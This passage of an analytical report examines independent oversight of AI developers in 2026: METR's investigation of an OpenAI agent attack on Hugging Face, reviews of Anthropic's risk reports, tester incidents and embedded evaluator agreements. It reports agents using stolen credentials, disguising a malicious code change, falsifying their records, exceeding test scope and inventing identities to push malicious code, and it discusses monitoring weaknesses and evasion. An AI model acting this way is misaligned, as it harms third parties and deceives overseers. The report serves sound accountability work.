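It also doesn't cover changes of tone. OpenAI commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone as well as on confidential information, and the team made some changes in response. The team disclosed that it had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this had influenced some of its decisions when drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. The team stands by its findings, but its disclosure is unusually direct evidence that assessors who depend on a company's goodwill for access can feel pressure even when the company isn't paying them.

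### The model they couldn't run and the model they had to trust

The team couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team therefore couldn't test whether the model would behave differently with a solvable task or clearer instructions, and had to infer the agents' motives from the records they had left.

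Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible precaution, and outside testers had security incidents of their own in 2026. But OpenAI encrypted the model and did not announce destroying it, so supervised experiments may still be possible.

The amount of material was another problem. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records and summarise what they found. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team could check only parts of it.

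The team caught several errors. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

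GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The team saw no sign that it was lying in its analysis but could not rule this out. A model from another company would have avoided this conflict of interest, though OpenAI might well have refused to let a competitor's system read its unredacted records.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Message counts are fairly easy to check. The team also looked for the agents that had written a random sample of 100 messages, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Claims about why the agents joined the attack depend much more on the AI-written summaries, although the team read the key passages it quoted.

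### How independent was it?

Critics objected to OpenAI calling the arrangement an independent investigation. They pointed out that OpenAI had decided which dates, questions and records the team could examine, and that it could cut parts of the result and refuse to invite the same people again. One critic wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes.

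The investigators called their work "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was under way, given them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered their questions openly. Neither report indicates that it was obliged to do any of this.

The critics are right about the terms, but the power to redact seems to have done less damage than they feared. The published report contains plenty that makes OpenAI look bad, including agents that falsified their own records. The narrow scope was a bigger problem, because readers can at least learn that a redacted detail is missing, while an agreement on scope can keep a whole subject out of an investigation.

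An example emerged less than two weeks later. Nolan (2026) reported on 7 September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, in events much like the start of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not disclosed this and confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI had said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and it may not have considered the wiki takeover comparable. But the outside team could not investigate whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

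### What a root-cause investigation needs

In late July, METR had published its own proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR asked for. The team at OpenAI got about half of that access.

| What METR asked for | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
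| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

The last two items matter most for finding the cause. OpenAI found that cheating increased during training, but that doesn't prove which part of the training caused it. Retraining a model without some of the data could provide much better evidence, though it would be expensive and would require the company to share some of its most valuable secrets.

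Searching the training records would be easier to arrange. OpenAI has already done it, so an outside team could repeat the searches on the company's premises without taking any data away. Evaluators already working inside a company, as developers pledged to allow later in the year, could do this sooner than a team that first has to negotiate terms.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. In May it had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It proposes that companies log every such incident and reserve full investigations for the most serious ones, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them in depth.

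## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has had METR review its safety arguments since 2025. No accident prompted these reviews, whereas OpenAI invited METR in after one. Anthropic writes a risk report in which it argues how much danger its models pose and why. METR reads a fuller version than the public gets and publishes its opinion. In November 2026 METR also published its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

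### The first reviews

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the Claude models of mid-2025 would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". The report was practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic released it in October 2025 with an internal review and a review by METR.

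In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the report's conclusion. METR saw drafts with and without redactions and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review (METR, 2025). The revisions probably improved the report, but they left readers unable to tell how good Anthropic's self-assessment had been before METR started asking questions.

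The 2026 reviews are clearer about which version METR reviewed. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it commented separately on the version of 11 February and the one it received on 3 March, and explained the differences. The copy METR had for that review included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

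METR agreed with the report's conclusion because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had found limits to its abilities and nobody had publicly reported it automating a key field. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and planned changes to the text. METR wrote an updated review to cover these, but its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

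### What the August 2026 report claims

Anthropic's next report covers the models the company had on 15 July 2026, including "Model 2", which it used only internally. The report deals with the dangers of misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer did not intend), AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. Much of the argument concerns what the models are able to do, and Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic also argues that it is unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, given its experience with earlier models, how it trained these and the results of its tests. If a model turned out to be misaligned, Anthropic would rely on monitoring and other safeguards to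 limit the damage.

Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment it already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from a hidden fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

Anthropic's report contains some admissions that an organisation wanting only to look safe would have left out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several of them. Anthropic had exposed models' chains of thought to grading during training, as OpenAI had. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and in one instance it had run unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

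### METR agrees, but for a different reason

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR and released on 20 October, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

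Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends on the models' limited abilities. Each new model is likely to be more capable, which weakens the argument, and the review appeared three months after the date it covers. Good safeguards or strong evidence of alignment might still have applied to later models, but Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

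METR's reviewers had read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its risk report, and these led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how a monitor fails could help someone evade it. But the omission made Anthropic look better, and readers would not have known this if METR had not mentioned it.

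The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions but could not check that evidence against Anthropic's records.

Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and its comments led to minor changes in wording and methodology but not in the conclusions. Readers know about the veto right only because METR published the review and mentioned it. If Anthropic had blocked a less favourable review, readers might never have heard of it, much as New Yorkers did not see the bias audits that some employers paid for and then kept private.

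Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it withholds information that could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is to let outside evaluators see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their review under the older terms, without this access. More access could help METR find what is wrong with the monitoring, but Anthropic would still have to fix it.

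### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic?

METR's second assessment that autumn, published on 5 November, relied on much more than a report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

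METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate, figures from Bot Mutiny | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
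|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Even the higher figures apply to tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding without this qualification, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

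METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

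Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

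Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold speed-up. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

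Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since its best estimate was below the threshold of two. But the statement left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was, and readers need both to judge a claim about a threshold. An outsider with access to the private version could point out these omissions without revealing the secrets behind the estimate.

### What Anthropic redacted

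Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

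METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might therefore have interpreted it differently.

This was a much bigger gap than in some of METR's earlier work. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents operating inside the companies without authorisation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, unless otherwise noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

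### Checking claims or producing evidence

The October review checked a company's claims, while the November assessment produced new evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, had argued in September that producing new evidence was more urgent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, so a certificate that a company had followed its own safety plan could mean very little. Cotra wants outsiders to form their own hypotheses about risk, look for evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

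In practice the two jobs overlap. The November team did its own interviews and analysis, but much of its data came from Anthropic, and its access to the company's systems and unreleased models was restricted. This is close to what Buck recommended, with the company supplying most of the facts and outsiders analysing them.

Even a request for evidence can improve a company's self-assessment. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that later, while assembling material for METR, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else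 as serious.

### Should investigators publish the evidence?

Cotra's first reason for publishing evidence is that AI companies need to learn from each other before they can agree on safety standards. Competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share information privately, so they mostly learn from each other's public papers. But these papers rarely include enough detail for another company to copy a method and see whether it works.

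This is a good argument for publishing more about how Anthropic monitors its agents, as long as the details don't help anyone evade the monitors, but a weaker one for publishing the November evidence. Publishing that evidence would tell the public more about the risk, but if a rival used details of Anthropic's training methods to catch up, the race that worries Cotra might speed up. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in saying this.

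Cotra also wants to bring in scientists from outside the companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster progress, so they might prefer stricter standards. They can do a fair amount with published data. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The estimate assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and Kwa was giving a personal opinion that some colleagues did not share.

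In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) did a similar calculation with the November results, without seeing the unredacted version. The calculation treats progress as coming from more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must now contribute three.

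Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so tripling the rate of improvement without extra computing power takes nine times as much labour (3²). Cotra puts the initial speed-up at four to nine times. This rises to perhaps ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Ten is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

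If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives a total of 2.8 units, of which algorithms contribute 1.8, and the labour needed is 1.8², or about three times as much as before. The labour estimate therefore depends heavily on whether 1.9 or 1.4 is closer to the truth, and the evidence that might help outside scientists decide is largely redacted.

| What METR concluded | What the public can examine | What readers have to trust |
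|---|---|---|
| Risk from misalignment was low in July | Anthropic's redacted report and METR's reasons | METR's reading of the full report |
| Anthropic's monitoring is weaker than it looks | METR's statement | The withheld examples |
| Progress is about twice as fast | The AECI results and how they vary with the method | Scores of unreleased models, and much other evidence |
| AI causes most of the acceleration | METR's estimate of about 80% | Its reasons |
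| Nothing obvious will prevent further acceleration | METR's conclusion | Its analysis of possible bottlenecks |

Readers can test the claim about speed far better than the claims about its cause and future, but the scores of unreleased models matter even for the claim about speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could explain the results as a single jump, with progress otherwise as fast as before. That explanation no longer fits when Anthropic's internal models are included.

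Cotra's last reason is that published evidence lets people judge the evaluators. This matters because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in the pilot and again in May, October and November. The risk may have been low each time, but a lenient reviewer would also have agreed each time. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

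METR's criticisms are some evidence against the charge of leniency. METR said publicly that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker in private and that its statement about the speed-up could have been more informative. Readers can judge the objections to the survey for themselves because METR explains them, but they can't judge the monitoring examples or METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.

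Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and that even METR's report on the Hugging Face attack omitted the prompts its investigators had used. But the November evidence could be checked in other ways. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. A second team of evaluators could also study the unredacted material and publish its own estimate of how much of the acceleration is due to AI. This would be especially useful because the people who have seen the evidence are unsure how to interpret it.

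## Security and competitive costs of outside access: the tester incidents of 2026

Every extra team that runs an unreleased model or reads unredacted files increases the risk of a leak or other failure. In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that models in cyberattack tests involving outside bodies had attacked real targets. METR then disclosed two security incidents of its own.

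### Tests that reached real organisations

Irregular, a security company, builds practice networks for measuring how well a model can attack computers. The model must break in and find a hidden piece of data, and it runs without the filters that would block such attacks in the public version. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access during these tests, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this led to the three break-ins by Claude models that the company disclosed in July. One victim had the same name as the fictional target, and the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of that victim's data.

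Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed, nor had the first two victims Anthropic managed to contact. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a similar test (OpenAI, 2026). *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let one of Meta's models onto the internet too.

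Blaming outside testers for this is only partly fair. The Claude runs were Anthropic's own evaluations in an environment built by a supplier, and Anthropic had the transcripts all along.

The case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a clearer example of an outside assessor's mistake. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but did not tell them how they were allowed to use it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm to anyone.

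AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. The team was relying on general monitoring because nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and admitted that it had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough. OpenAI says it learned of its model's part on 3 August, six days after AISI stopped the runs.

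### New conditions for testers

On 4 August OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and how quickly testers must report an incident. Three days later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it would also give testers recommended security controls for riskier work. Neither announcement sets out the rules themselves. OpenAI kept working with Irregular, which later tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model solved 86 of 226 attack challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a poorly isolated test could do more damage than before.

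Anthropic was more specific. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them with a set of practices, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and check this before each evaluation.
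- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs start.
- Confirm that the task has a solution within the rules, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look elsewhere.
- Give the model instructions about what it may touch, instead of telling it that it has no internet access.
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

These are sensible precautions, and Anthropic says it follows them too. But they take time, and evaluators sometimes get less than a week with a model. A tester that needs internet access also has to work out with Anthropic whether the tester can reliably stop a run that goes wrong, which gives Anthropic some influence over how outsiders test its model.

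### METR's stolen key and exposed data

Attackers can also target the tester. METR (2026) reported that in March one of its researchers had put an AI-written app on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login. An attacker found the server and stole a key that let METR use a developer's public models. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000.

The developer had given METR free credits, so there was no bill to alert anyone, and METR had no way at the time to set a spending limit on the key. METR's staff were also used to heavy traffic and odd error messages from large evaluations.

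In May, someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. During the same period, a bug in its public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible. METR had meant the database holding that data to contain only material from public models, but some sensitive model outputs had got in by accident. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty.

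METR believes no sensitive information was taken in either incident. This is a self-assessment, though a security firm METR hired helped it investigate. The finding seems solid for March, because the researcher had no access to sensitive material. For May it depends more on METR's logs. The hackers had probed the faulty service in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered the bug. To reach the sensitive transcripts, they would also have had to pick them out without triggering an error message. METR had taken the service offline after the tip-off and then restored it without noticing the bug.

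METR called both incidents near-misses. It showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing, and made minor wording changes in response.

### Are the companies any safer?

Keeping outsiders away would have prevented AISI's incident and METR's, but not the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test inside OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, before the attack, it had not monitored all the training and testing in which models used tools. Anthropic conceded that its cyber evaluations had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. In a separate mistake that involved no outside tester, Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats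 with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Ten of AISI's 122 runs were bad, a far higher rate than the six that Anthropic initially found among 141,006. The difference can't show which organisation was more careful, because the test conditions were not the same. AISI had combined open internet access with a very hard task, and in some runs its instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Most of Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be offline.

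A small tester can be easier to break into than a developer, even if it is just as conscientious, because it has fewer resources for security. In the spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. METR responded to its incidents by hiring a security lead and planning to add a full-time engineer. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, which a small non-profit might struggle to afford.

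The risk also depends on the kind of access. Running a model without its safeguards can harm people uninvolved in the test. Reading a risk report or interviewing staff doesn't pose that risk, although the notes still need protection. The tester incidents therefore strongly support strict conditions on live cyber tests, but they are a much weaker reason for refusing to show an assessor the company's records.

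### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Developers also fear that openness will help their rivals, whether through published findings or through assessors who carry secrets from one company to another. Everyone else might worry about this too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the danger can grow when they know more about each other's abilities.

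Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

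Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2. One has a capability of 1.6 and the other 1.2.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each expects a 50% chance of winning. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.98 would raise that chance by one percentage point, but it would also add a 2% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Both teams therefore take full precautions, so there is no disaster.

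If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each sets s to half of c. The stronger team chooses s = 0.8 and the weaker one s = 0.6. The stronger team wins by 0.8 to 0.6, with a 20% risk of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, the weaker team knows it is behind. It gets nothing if it loses, so it would give up almost all its precautions to win, bringing its score close to 1.2. The stronger team can't let its own score fall below that, so it can keep a safety level of only 0.4. It wins with a 60% risk of disaster.

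Public knowledge can also reduce risk. A team with a capability of 1.9 that knows its rival has only 0.5 can take full precautions and still win. On average, though, public knowledge adds more risk in close races than it removes in easy ones. The first column of figures below gives the average risk over all possible capabilities, and the other two show it with one assumption changed in each.

| What the teams know | Risk with e = 1 | Risk with e = 0.5 | Risk with e = 1 and precautions half as costly |
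|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 8% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% | 23% |

The zeros depend on the choice of μ. If μ is 1 instead of 2, skimping on safety matters more to the result, and even teams that know nothing run a 50% risk when e is 1.

### Sharing safety methods

The result concerns knowledge of capability, and a good deal of what outsiders might publish is about safety. Suppose a company publishes a monitoring method that halves how much precautions slow a team down. The score becomes c − s/2. This ranks the teams exactly as 2c − s would, so the method has the same effect as doubling everyone's capability. In the example with public capabilities, the gap between the teams grows from 0.4 to 0.8, and the risk falls from 60% to 20%. The last column of the table shows the average effect. (A method that merely made careless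 work less deadly might help less, because teams could respond by being more careless.)

In July, OpenAI's disclosure led a direct competitor to search its own records, stop its cyber tests and fix them. Anthropic later used details of the Hugging Face attack to build simulated tests for its models.

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is closer to the kind of knowledge that worries Armstrong and colleagues. Their model gives some support to redacting the scores of unreleased models, but less to hiding what companies already advertise, such as the benchmark results of models on sale.

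Secrecy also has a drawback within the model. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can get in the way of trust, and lower enmity reduces the risk in the table by almost half when both capabilities are public. They also suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow. Rivals that knew nothing about each other's work would find such an agreement hard to check.

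### Does exposure make people less frank?

Trade groups had told NTIA that publishing internal assessments would make companies less honest with themselves. Companies plausibly have reason to be less frank, since an organisation that a model had hacked could use an admission against the developer in court, and The Next Web's headline about bioweapon filters came from Anthropic's own risk report. Candour doesn't always earn much credit either. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the July disclosures were a stunt to show how powerful the models were.

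Irregular's behaviour fits the argument. Its spokesperson declined to tell The Record whether the same fault had affected other clients, because the investigation was still going on (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did not answer questions about possible legal action. But a company that refuses to talk to a reporter can still keep honest internal records.

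Anthropic became franker as outside scrutiny increased. On 30 July it said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic (2026) said the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It admitted that what Claude had written did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed, and said it had been in a hurry to disclose. By then it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate. The prospect of METR reading the transcripts may have encouraged the correction, but Anthropic might have made it anyway after further analysis.

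These anecdotes cover what organisations say in public. The worry is about what engineers write in internal messages and incident logs, which none of the 2026 disclosures measures. Better evidence would come from comparing these records before and after staff learned that outsiders would read them. METR's investigation could provide a little of this evidence, because Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with METR, which can compare their accounts with what the company has published.

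## Evaluators working inside the companies: promises and terms in late 2026

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work on a company's premises with access to some of its internal systems. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay promising them much the same access as employees and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" the same day, and within days OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

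METR had already spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and had been working at Anthropic since August. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted more access of this kind. The usual test of a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which nobody can learn by questioning the model.

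Working on the premises may also be safer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the AI governance research group GovAI published nine days after the pledges, argues that a developer can give embedded assessors deeper access under stronger security controls. An assessor who reads sensitive transcripts on the developer's own machines doesn't need to keep copies on a small non-profit's server. METR exposed some model outputs in May because it had stored them on its own server.

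### What the companies wanted to control

By October the companies and the evaluators were negotiating over what the promises meant. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would carry them to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

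The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR worked inside both companies that summer, and people can't forget how one company trains its models when they visit the next. A ban on working with more than one company at once would do little harm if it applied to individuals, because METR could send different people to each. If it applied to whole organisations, companies would quickly run out of evaluators, because few organisations can do this work. Having employees watch the evaluators could do more harm than it appears to, since an engineer may not admit that a monitor is unreliable while a colleague is listening.

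Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows the problem, because the speed at which Anthropic's unreleased models are improving is evidence about danger that competitors would also want. A rule that protects trade secrets but forbids hiding evidence of risk doesn't settle whether a company may withhold such information.

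OpenAI had set out its own view of the work on 22 September. It named four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a finding that would help someone get past a monitor, but there is less reason to wait when the finding is about the company's past conduct. A long enough delay could also keep a warning back until after the model's release.

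### The four agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The four organisations have very different tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols that include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four good choices.

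| | What it will examine | What it can see | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and earlier versions of them, some unreleased; training data, test results and monitoring records; some researchers | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own checks may have missed | Versions of the model saved during the run, with samples of transcripts and monitoring records | The public, after redaction |
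| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety arguments | The public, for released models; a board committee, in full |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings for the public |

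METR has unusual freedom over its method. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitors.

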